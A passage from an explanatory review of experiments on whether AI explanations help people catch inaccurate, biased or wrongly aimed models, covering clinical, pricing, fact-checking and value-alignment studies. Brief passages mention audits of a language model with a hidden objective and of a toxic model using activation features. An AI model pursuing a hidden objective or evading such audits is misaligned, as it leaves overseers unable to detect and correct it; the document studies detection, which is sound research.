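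The model's fault was inaccuracy rather than a different objective, since it and the participants were both trying to estimate the price. The participants were members of the public who were new to the model. The researchers had found the bathroom problem by reading the weights, and they note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. The formula therefore helped people who studied it in advance to look for weaknesses, even though it hindered people who were pricing one flat after another.

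### Can an explanation expose a cue that nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked people to judge a whole model instead of single predictions. They trained image classifiers on pictures in which one category had an irrelevant mark, such as a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. A classifier can learn to rely on this mark, called a spurious cue, and then fail on pictures without it.

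In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw a heat map, a ranking of the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, or concept scores, which measure how much a named concept such as "stripes" affects the output.

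| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are median ratings. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether people clearly rejected the flawed model, and only those who had both the warning and the concept scores did. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who did not know about the cue.

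The median ratings are slightly more encouraging. Among people who received no warning, the flawed model's median rating was one point lower than the sound model's if they saw heat maps or concept scores, and the same if they saw only predictions. The explanations may have made people hesitate, which could prompt them to look more closely. The warning also lowered the sound model's rating among people who saw concept scores, so part of its effect may have been general suspicion. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to confirm either possibility.

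Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations directly, without users. If a picture contains no hospital tag, a heat map has no tag to highlight, so someone who checks only untagged pictures will probably miss the problem. Heat maps also gave false alarms when the researchers added a tag to a picture, often highlighting the tag even for sound models that did not rely on it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations of this type may detect unknown spurious cues after all. But it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and a method can contain the necessary information in a form that an ordinary user can't extract.

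The flawed classifiers in Adebayo and colleagues' study were meant to name the breed, which was the right goal, but they relied on the wrong cue. Users in the study did not have to decide whether that goal was right.

### Clinicians with a systematically biased model

The experiment that comes closest to a mismatch of objectives involved clinicians and deliberately biased models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited hospital clinicians in 13 American states, 457 of whom completed at least one case. The clinicians received nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that each patient's condition was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

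Two of the cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' accuracy on their own. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to also see explanations, which highlighted regions of the patient's chest X-ray.

One bias made the model give a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations for these patients pointed to irrelevant features like low bone density. A careful reader could therefore have seen a sign of the bias in the explanations.

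| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 percentage points |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model improved it. Clinicians who saw explanations of the biased model lost 2.3 points less accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The best estimate is that explanations undid about a fifth of the loss, though they may have had no benefit or undone more than half of it. Explaining the standard model also added only a small gain, and the ranges of uncertainty for the gains with and without explanations overlap widely.

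To diagnose the model's problem from a highlighted bone, the clinician has to realise that low bone density is a sign of age, that the model is therefore using age, and that age is a poor reason to blame pneumonia for this patient's condition. The bias was also a pattern across patients, but each explanation covered one patient and each clinician saw at most three biased predictions. Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare thousands of patients to find the bias in the health-care algorithm, because no single patient's record would have revealed it.

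Jabbour and colleagues' biased models were inaccurate, but they had the same objective as the clinicians, who were scored on whether they identified the diseases correctly. The bias resembles a mismatch of objectives in one way, because it pushed the advice in the same direction for a whole group of patients. But it should have been easier to spot than a mismatch. If a model gave too little weight to missed pneumonia, the highlighted regions could all be in the lungs and look reasonable.

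Explanations have also had modest effects in other medical experiments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

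*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a clearer positive result, but all the diagnostic advice in that experiment was correct. Explanations could therefore have improved accuracy just by persuading people to accept the advice, and the study cannot show whether they would help people reject a bad recommendation.

### What do the averages across experiments show?

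*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tested several conditions or measured several outcomes, so together they yielded 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

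Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, the experiments found no complementarity, which would require the team to outperform both partners working alone.

Explanations made no significant difference. Teams did worse than the better partner alone, with an effect size (g) of −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. They did better than people alone, with a g of 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. These comparisons are mostly between different experiments, so a benefit could be hidden if researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks. But with 142 effect sizes from conditions with explanations and 228 from those without, a large general benefit would probably have been visible.

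The partners' relative ability mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both (0.46), and when the AI was better, the team fell short of it (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. People were 55% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the team 69%. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

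Most of these studies measured accuracy or something similar, which can hide the benefit of correcting an objective. If the clinician in the pneumonia case overrode the model and treated all hundred patients, the team would score very badly on accuracy, even though the clinician had prevented most of the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that account for how serious different errors are, partly because people may be worth keeping in a process if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes.

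The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 results cover only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and include 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The pattern is similar, with teams doing better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better partner (−0.35), although only 171 effect sizes allow the second comparison. Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks that loss to −0.20.

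In the new data, however, explanations are associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this link as something to test in future experiments, because they examined many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and because studies with explanations may differ in other ways. They report no such link when the team is compared with whichever partner does better alone. Explanations may produce this pattern by making people follow the AI more often, which improves their results when the AI is the stronger partner.

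### Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

An experiment on used-car prices shows how this could happen. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on each car's photographs and specifications, and three quarters of it was right. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone.

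The study measured appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Because there were only two possible answers, this is the same as the share of correct final decisions. Explanations raised it from 61.8% to 63.9% for people who saw only the overall advice, and from 63.1% to 66.9% for people who also saw the separate verdicts. The combined effect was statistically significant in the planned one-sided test.

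The whole gain came from right advice, which participants followed 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Since 75% of the advice was right, the change in accuracy was about

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 3 percentage points.

People therefore scored better by agreeing with the model more often, without getting better at recognising bad advice. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, well above the average of any group. If people changed their behaviour in the same way with a model that was wrong three quarters of the time, explanations would lower their accuracy by about half a point. People who read the one-sided arguments in the exam-question study also accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

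Seeing the separate verdicts also made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect appeared only when the two verdicts matched, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that matching verdicts were no more reliable than conflicting ones.

This test again used an inaccurate model rather than one with the wrong objective, since participants and the AI were both judging whether the price was fair. Extra agreement could do more harm when the model has the wrong objective. By the clinician's values, the pneumonia model gives the wrong advice for every patient with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, so an explanation that makes the clinician more willing to accept that advice can only do harm.

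People were much better at telling right advice from wrong in a fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict and two documents they could open. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants either used the verdict or chose to do more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

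The table puts the two experiments side by side. For the fact-checking task, choosing to do more research counts as rejecting the advice.

| Task and type of explanation | Right advice followed, without → with explanation | Wrong advice rejected, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Car prices, reasons for the advice | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Fact-checking, reasons for the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 64.5% → 60.5% |
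| Fact-checking, reasons for uncertainty | 72.8% → 71.4% | 64.5% → 67.9% |

None of the differences in the fact-checking experiment was statistically significant. People were more cautious with the uncertainty explanations, as the researchers had hoped, but the experiment was only large enough to reliably detect medium-sized or larger effects.

The documents probably mattered more than the explanations. Participants reported using the documents for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three people never opened one. The explanations seem to have replaced some checking of the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with them. Some participants used both and noticed when an explanation did not match the documents. One wrote that the explanations sometimes helped them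 "spot errors in the AI's logic".

The AI in this experiment also made only factual errors, which people could check independently using the documents. Similar documents would be less useful for detecting a wrong objective. For example, people might use them to confirm that a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia, but not that missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

In another study, the explanations concerned the objective itself. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that suggests changes to hospital shift plans, such as giving a nurse a day off when it forecasts too many staff. It looks for changes that reduce a penalty for wrong staffing levels and broken scheduling rules. Each explanation names the part of the penalty that the change reduces most, for instance "reduction of overstaffing".

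The nurses and shift planners who tried the prototype generally liked the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly affect whether they accepted the advice or how confident they were in their decisions. A separate display of the forecasts' uncertainty reduced their confidence, and they often misread the display.

The study did not include a deliberately wrong objective, and its acceptance rates could not show whether users had noticed a mismatch. Planners also have to consider what nurses want, which is not part of the penalty that Rollwagen and colleagues describe. A planner might read "reduction of overstaffing", understand it and still keep the nurse on the shift because the nurse had asked to work it. That refusal would look the same in the data as failing to recognize good advice.

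### Would people recognise a different goal?

In most of these experiments, researchers could mark an answer right or wrong without asking participants what they valued. To test whether people notice that a model has the wrong objective, researchers would need a model that gets the facts right, participants whose values they know, and a score based on those values.

Some studies from earlier sections meet part of this standard. In the scout experiment, the researchers knew the participants' goals, but the robots were trying to learn those goals, and nobody had to decide whether to reject a robot's objective. The human teams that audited a language model for a hidden objective were not using the model to make a decision of their own. The parole experiment is more encouraging, because information about how the model treated different groups apparently helped people act on a value that an accuracy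 score would not have measured.

People might recognise a wrong objective more easily than a wrong cue if somebody described the objective plainly. To spot a wrong cue, the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had to interpret marks on an X-ray. A clinician who reads "this model treats a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary treatment as equally bad" could object without knowing how the model works. Most of the explanations in these experiments gave reasons for a prediction but didn't state the model's objective.

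The pneumonia model would be a good way to test this directly. Researchers could first ask clinicians how they weigh misses against false alarms, then give them advice based on correct probabilities and a cut-off of 0.5. Some clinicians would see the advice with a heat map, some would see it with the cut-off stated in plain words, and some would see only the advice. The researchers should also ask the clinicians what they think is wrong with the model, because they could override it for the right patient without understanding the problem.

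For example, a clinician who sees "do not treat" for a patient with a probability of 0.3 may conclude that the model underestimates the risk. The clinician would be right to treat that patient, but might also ignore the same advice for a patient with a probability of 0.05. By the clinician's own weighting, treating the second patient has an expected loss of 0.95, compared with 0.45 for not treating.

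## When can an explanation improve a decision at all?

When explanations make no difference in an experiment, the explanations may be poor, or the task may be one where no explanation could help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) proposes a way to check the second possibility before recruiting participants. It treats an explanation as a signal whose value is how much it improves a particular decision. The revised version (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) applies the idea to earlier experiments and to a simulated audit of language models.

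### What is a signal worth?

The calculation starts from an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each signal occurs with each possible state of the world. This reasoner updates their beliefs correctly and picks the action with the highest expected utility. With a signal V, they can expect

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V] ],

where s is the true state, a is the action and u is the utility. R(∅) is the best they can do with no signal, by taking the same action every time. The value of the signal is R(V) − R(∅).

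Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the patients in the pneumonia clinic have a 5% chance of pneumonia and half have a 30% chance, and that their records show which group they are in. A miss is again nine times as bad as a false alarm. Without the records, an ideal reasoner treats everyone, for an average loss of 0.825. With the records, the reasoner treats only the second group, and the average loss falls to 0.575. The records are worth the difference, 0.25 per patient.

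Hullman and colleagues define three quantities. One is the theoretic value of explanation, which is the most an ideal reasoner could gain from telling patients apart. Here it is the full 0.25.

The potential human-complementary value excludes what people already know. If clinicians on their own make the right choice for 90% of the patients in each group, an ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions would have an average loss of 0.70. Adding the records would reduce this loss by 0.125, which is half of the original gain.

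The behavioural value is the measured difference in average results between people who see the explanation and those who don't. An explanation that cut the clinicians' loss from 0.70 to 0.65 would achieve 40% of the 0.125 reduction available, even though the effect would look small. The behavioural value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by treating everyone alike.

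In Hullman and colleagues' example with real house prices, knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the reasoner already had people's own price estimates, the same facts reduced the error by only 9 points.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Software usually calculates an explanation z from the case x and the model's prediction ŷ. Proposition 1 in the revised paper concerns explanations of this kind:

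R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ).

An ideal reasoner who has the case x and the prediction ŷ gains nothing from the explanation z. The case and the prediction together determine the explanation, so seeing it can't change the probability of pneumonia or the best action. The formal proof uses a theorem by Blackwell, which implies that if someone could produce one signal from another without knowing the true state, the original signal is worth at least as much for any decision. By the same reasoning, the prediction also adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs.

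In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability*, Hullman concludes that the task sets the upper limit on performance, so changing the explanation method, for example from a heat map to a SHAP display, can't raise it. If an ideal reasoner would gain little from the details of each case, the task is a poor test of explanations.

Real people can still benefit, because they don't extract all the information in a case. Someone who misreads a long record may find a short list of the main factors easier to use. Someone who understands the record but chooses carelessly can compare the list with their own idea of what matters to judge whether to accept the prediction. A person who knows nothing about the subject has no basis for that comparison. According to Hullman and colleagues, such a person needs an explanation that directly contains information about the answer, such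 as the probability that the prediction is correct.

### Why did random highlights help?

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. On their own, people were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time. People who saw the model's prediction were right 61.9% of the time. Some also saw a heat map of the ten words with the largest weights in the model, or two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. Another group saw a heat map that highlighted words at random.

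In the re-analysis by Hullman and colleagues, heat maps added 0.10 to accuracy, examples added 0.08 and random heat maps added 0.07.

A random choice of words contains no information about whether a review is fake, so most of the benefit may have come from persuasion. Lai and Tan found that people followed the model's verdict 73.4% of the time with random heat maps and 78.7% with real ones. Someone who follows the model in a share t of cases, with no idea which verdicts are right, will be correct in a share

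0.87t + 0.13(1 − t)

of cases. That gives 67% for the random heat maps and 71% for the real ones. People who saw the real ones were actually right 72.5% of the time, so they needed hardly any ability to recognise good advice.

Lai and Tan also told some participants, falsely, that the model was only 50% accurate. Those people still did significantly better than people who heard nothing about its accuracy. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

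The real heat maps' extra 0.03 could reflect useful content, or just more convincing highlights. Showing people the highlighted words without the verdict is a cleaner test, since it gave them no advice to follow. Their accuracy improved slightly but significantly. Lai and Tan suspect that participants had picked up a pattern from the training examples, such as that fake reviews often contain "my", and used the highlights to look for it. If so, the explanation helped people extract more from the text.

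Hullman and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Four kinds of highlighted text, including one chosen by experts, had effects near zero. Most readers can tell whether a reviewer liked something, and the theory predicts effects near zero when people's own decisions already contain most of the available information.

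The estimated upper limits are less certain than the theory suggests. Almost every review is unique, so an ideal reasoner who knew the whole dataset would know which reviews were fake. To avoid this, the researchers grouped similar reviews and treated each group as one signal. The original participants read the full texts, which contain details the groups leave out, so they could in principle beat the limit. The researchers also had to recreate the explanations for the hotel reviews because the dataset did not include the ones participants had seen.

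### Explaining what people are missing

If decisions could improve because people fail to use some of the available information, an explanation could point to that information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, tested this with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with a model's help. They labelled two of the six facts about each house "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people would struggle to use them. One model used all six facts, another used only the four that people could understand, and the two were about equally accurate.

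Some participants saw an ordinary SHAP display. Others saw a display that also highlighted the features through which the model added information missing from people's own estimates. The table shows how much the model's help reduced participants' average error when the model used all six facts.

| What participants saw with the prediction | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 percentage points |
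| SHAP | 5.88 percentage points |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 percentage points |

The highlights helped by about one point, while SHAP alone had no effect. With the other model, which had less to add, the highlighted display reduced error by only 5.31 points, so the benefit didn't come just from showing highlights. But the researchers had created the gap in people's knowledge themselves. In practice, someone would first have to collect enough unaided decisions to find out what people overlook.

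People may leave much of a model's information unused even when they see its predictions. Guo and colleagues also analysed judgements from more than 5,000 people about whether videos were deepfakes. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, while people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the predictions, the figure for their decisions rose to only 30%.

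### When the unknown is the model's objective

In all of these experiments, people were trying to learn about the case. Suppose instead that the clinician wants to know whether the pneumonia model uses a cut-off of 0.5 or 0.1. For a patient with a 0.05 probability of pneumonia, the model recommends no treatment under either cut-off. An ideal reasoner who sees only the patient and the recommendation therefore learns nothing about the cut-off, but would learn it from a sentence that states it.

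Proposition 1 does not rule this out, because the explanation now also depends on which model the clinician is using, so the same patient and recommendation can come with two different explanations.

An explanation can reveal a wrong objective only if it differs between a model that has that objective and one that doesn't. A heat map would be the same for both versions, so it wouldn't help here. A stated cut-off is less useful to someone who has seen more of the model's behaviour. For example, an ideal reasoner who saw the recommendation for a patient with a probability of 0.3 would already know which version it was.

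Hullman also applies the argument about upper limits to audits, reasoning that an explanation is a function of the model and so can't contain more information than the model does. An ideal auditor who has the whole model therefore gains no information from an explanation. But an auditor who sees only prompts and answers can gain information from an explanation based on the model's activations.

The simulated audit in the revised paper is a first test of such a task. Hullman and colleagues trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test prompt, they picked one of the two at random to continue the text. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, acted as the auditor and judged whether the chosen model was toxic. In some conditions, it also saw descriptions of the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder. These explanations improved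 its accuracy by at most 0.04.

This small gain is weak evidence about what explanations can reveal. The auditor judged a model from a single text, whereas a real auditor could question the same model repeatedly. Qwen3-14B was told to act as a security analyst only when it received explanations. In that condition, it was also told to consider the generated text first, which may have limited its use of the features. The method for estimating the upper limit puts cases into groups that each have only one kind of explanation, so it can't separate what the explanation reveals about the model from what the prompt and answer reveal.

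Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a conflict of objectives more directly. In their theory, a lender builds a complex credit-scoring model, and a regulator with different priorities can see only a simple summary of it. The regulator permits only models whose summaries look acceptable. The paper compares a summary of the model's average behaviour with one that focuses on the variables most relevant to the conflict.

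They tested the general summary and the targeted one on credit records, with a regulator who wanted similar approval rates for minority and non-minority applicants. An unregulated lender would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often. The general summary reduced this gap to 0.9 points, and the targeted one almost eliminated it. Forcing the lender to use a simple, fully readable model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

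No people had to interpret the summaries in this simulation, and the regulator knew which conflict to look for. Blattner and colleagues also show that a simple model can be the better choice when the two sides' objectives are very different or a short summary can't capture the difference. Still, the result suggests that an explanation meant to reveal a mismatch should focus on that mismatch, even if it describes the rest of the model less well.

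### Whose utility?

All of these values depend on a utility function that somebody has to supply. In the clinic example, the records were worth 0.25 to a clinician with a threshold of 10%, but they would be worth nothing to one with a threshold of 40%, because that clinician would treat neither group.

Hullman and colleagues propose repeating the calculation for every possible threshold when the right weights are uncertain. This can show whether one signal is better than another for every clinician, however they weigh misses against false alarms. But it doesn't help if the list of outcomes is incomplete.

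A reader's comment on *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman's blog post about the framework, describes an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. The counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, and the student enrols out of indignation. The explanation makes her decision worse by the benchmark of expected regret, but it lets her act on a value that the benchmark leaves out. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researchers may have specified the decision problem wrongly.

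A related problem can affect experiments. Hullman points out that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. Decisions that were good under the first rule can then look like mistakes.

### Does the person have to be able to check the advice?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps with a single decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice, and that explanations usually fail because they don't allow this. If a model states that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check the answer by following the line. If a model highlights the words that made it classify a film review as positive, the person still has to read the review to check the classification.

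Even a model that is usually wrong can improve decisions if people can verify its answers. In one example, a person identifies images correctly 80% of the time and the model is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let the person tell when it is right. The person accepts those answers and works out the rest alone, which raises accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people verify the model's answer, the team did better than either the person or the model alone. The team outperformed both in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw the model's confidence without an explanation. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification.

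Hullman and colleagues reply that verifiability is essential only for people who know nothing about the task. Others can benefit from an explanation that doesn't show the answer is correct, if it fits with what they already know and helps them use that knowledge.

The two sides also set different standards for success. Lai and Tan's heat maps raised accuracy by 0.10, which Hullman and colleagues count as a benefit. Fok and Weld count the same experiment as a failure because the team remained less accurate than the model. The random heat maps support Fok and Weld's suspicion that such gains often come from blind trust. The house-price experiment supports Hullman and colleagues' reply, because highlighting a feature reduced errors even though it did not let anyone verify a price.

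When an answer is easy to verify, people can also have little need for the model. When Warren and colleagues piloted their fact-checking task with five people, participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, because the documents were enough to judge the claim. The researchers changed the question and added a time limit to make people consider the AI's verdict.

Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and exclude audits, where they think faithful explanations may be more useful. But verification can also protect a person from a model with the wrong objective. In their example, a model recommends the nearest of a maze's three exits. A person can verify that it is the nearest if the model draws the shortest path to each exit, but not if it draws only the path to the recommended one. Similarly, if the delivery robot showed the time and hazard scores for routes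 A and C when B was closed, its owner could see that C was better by their own weights and reject A, without knowing the robot's weights. They would have to check every trip, though, because rejecting one route would not correct the robot's objective.

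## Do people rely on a model more wisely when it shares their values?

A person who cannot check a recommendation still has to decide how much to rely on the system that made it. Shared values should make that decision easier. If the delivery robot gave each goal the same weight as its owner does, the owner would only need to worry about whether its facts were right.

But the owner also has to know which kind of robot they have. Perceived value alignment is the extent to which a person believes that a model shares their values. It can differ from actual alignment, which depends on the model's objective. Trust is an attitude and reliance is something people do, so trust can also increase without reliance becoming more appropriate. Suppose a clinician hears that the pneumonia model is "cautious", trusts it more as a result, and accepts its advice not to treat the patient with a probability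 of 0.3. The clinician's reliance has become less appropriate, since by their own weighting the patient needed treatment.

### Does similarity lead to trust?

*More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) tested whether people trust agents more when the agents' values resemble their own. The 89 participants filled in a standard questionnaire that ranks ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then planned a hostage rescue with advice from five agents. The first agent's advice promoted the person's two most important values, the second agent's promoted the next two, and so on. All five gave the same practical warning about traces of gunpowder.

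Participants did not perceive the similarity that the researchers had designed, and rated the second agent as closer to their values than the first. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore analyzed perceived similarity instead, and found a rank correlation of 0.46 between how similar an agent seemed and how much people trusted it. When participants chose one agent to take into the building, more than 72% picked the one they had ranked highest on similarity and trust.

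This is evidence only about perceived alignment. People read a few sentences from an agent, then rated its similarity and its trustworthiness one after the other, so an agent whose advice merely sounded sensible could have scored well on both. The ratings also did not depend on whether the advice was good.

In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), participants faced dilemmas about allocating kidneys to patients. They received either no AI recommendation or one from an AI with values similar or dissimilar to their own. The dissimilar AI had the larger overall effect on their decisions. But when participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to switch if its values were similar to theirs.

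These results are compatible because a dissimilar AI presumably disagrees with people more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the similar AI disagrees with a person in 10 of 100 cases and the person switches in 4 of them. If the dissimilar AI disagrees in 40 cases and the person switches in 8, it changes twice as many decisions, even though the person switches in only 20% of disagreements rather than 40%.

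People can be right to switch to an AI's answer more readily when the AI shares their values. If they disagree with such an AI, one of the two has probably misjudged the facts or made some other mistake, and it could be the person. Disagreement with an AI that has different values may come only from that difference. But people can use this reasoning well only if they judge the AI's values correctly.

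### When a robot learns the person's values

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, changed the robot's actual objective. As in Bhat and Shi's search task, an agent advised people on when to send in an armoured robot. Twenty-four students each completed three missions of 40 buildings, with a different version of the agent for each mission. One version assumed the student shared the agent's weights on health and time. Another learned the student's weights but used them only to predict the student's behaviour and trust. The third learned the student's weights and adopted them as its own.

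| Version of the agent | Average trust (0 to 1) | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed shared weights | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Learned the weights but kept its own | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| Learned and adopted the weights | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

Trust and agreement were significantly higher with the version that adopted people's weights. Students also reported less frustration and felt they had performed better. Trust did not differ in this way in the scout experiment, where the robots learned people's values in every group.

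The performance score combined the health and time left at the end, weighted by the preferences each student had stated before the mission. It therefore measured success by the student's own values, which most experiments on reliance do not. The differences in this score were not significant, but a study of 24 people could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Bhat and colleagues suggest that the scores were similar because the display already gave students the threat level and the average search times, which was usually enough for them to decide alone. Students made much the same choices with every version, and the third version came to recommend what they would have done anyway. The number of recommendations counted as followed therefore rose by seven, though the agent's advice may not have changed any decisions.

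Their simulations also produced low trust in an agent with the right weights. When the simulated person and the agent were both extremely cautious, the agent recommended protection that often turned out to be unnecessary. The simulated person judged each recommendation by what happened afterwards, so a sound precaution against a threat that never appeared counted as a failure. Real people may not judge so strictly by outcomes, but anyone who does could lose trust in an agent that shares their values perfectly.

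### The same decision or the same reasons?

An adviser can agree with a person about what to do and disagree about why. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of agreement in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain and measured their values with a 21-item version of the questionnaire that Mehrotra and colleagues used. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each a conflict between two values. The researchers treated the option that served the participant's higher-scoring value as the one their values favoured.

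In one dilemma, somebody in a dead-end job receives a much better offer from a company with questionable ethics. A participant who valued fairness above achievement would see replies from three chatbots:

- The fully aligned adviser said to reject the job, because the person's work should not help an organisation that treats people unfairly.
- The decision-aligned adviser also said to reject it, but because walking away would strengthen the person's reputation.
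- The reason-aligned adviser said to take it, because the person could press for better conduct from inside.

Each chatbot kept its role through all eight dilemmas, and after each dilemma participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the reason-aligned chatbot 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-aligned one 29%. The reason-aligned chatbot's lead over each of the others was statistically significant.

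Park and colleagues suggest that people seek advice partly to consider alternatives. The reason-aligned adviser worked like a devil's advocate who argued from values the person already held. The researchers acknowledge that they recorded only which adviser people chose, so they do not know whether anyone wanted another perspective or reconsidered a decision.

Some participants may also have preferred the reason-aligned adviser because it gave them permission to do what they already wanted. In this sample, 88% ranked concern for others above achievement and power, so in half of the dilemmas the adviser usually told people that they could take the lucrative job, or charge a friend for a performance, and still be acting fairly or kindly. Exploratory analyses suggested that the preference for this adviser was stronger in those dilemmas. The questionnaire measures which value a person ranks higher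 in general, and the researchers did not treat it as a prediction of what that person would choose in a particular dilemma.

Matching reasons also made little difference when the decision was the same, and the fully aligned adviser led the decision-aligned one by only 1.9 percentage points. The materials may partly explain this, because some participants may not have noticed that the decision-aligned adviser was arguing from the other value. In a separate check, readers could usually identify the value behind a single reply, but when they compared two replies recommending the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5.

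### Asking for advice and handing over the task

Participants then considered using the same three chatbots for new tasks. For six of these, such as apologising to a friend or choosing which job candidates should advance, they said which chatbot they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. For each of five messages from friends who wanted advice, they chose whether to write the reply themselves or let a chatbot draft it. This time they could also refuse all three chatbots.

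| Choice | Lead of the fully aligned adviser over the reason-aligned one | Chose no adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask about a dilemma | −8.3 points | Not an option |
| Whom to consult on a new task | +6.7 points | 12% |
| Who may draft a message | +8.9 points | 27% |
| Who may act for the participant | +1.6 points | 38% |

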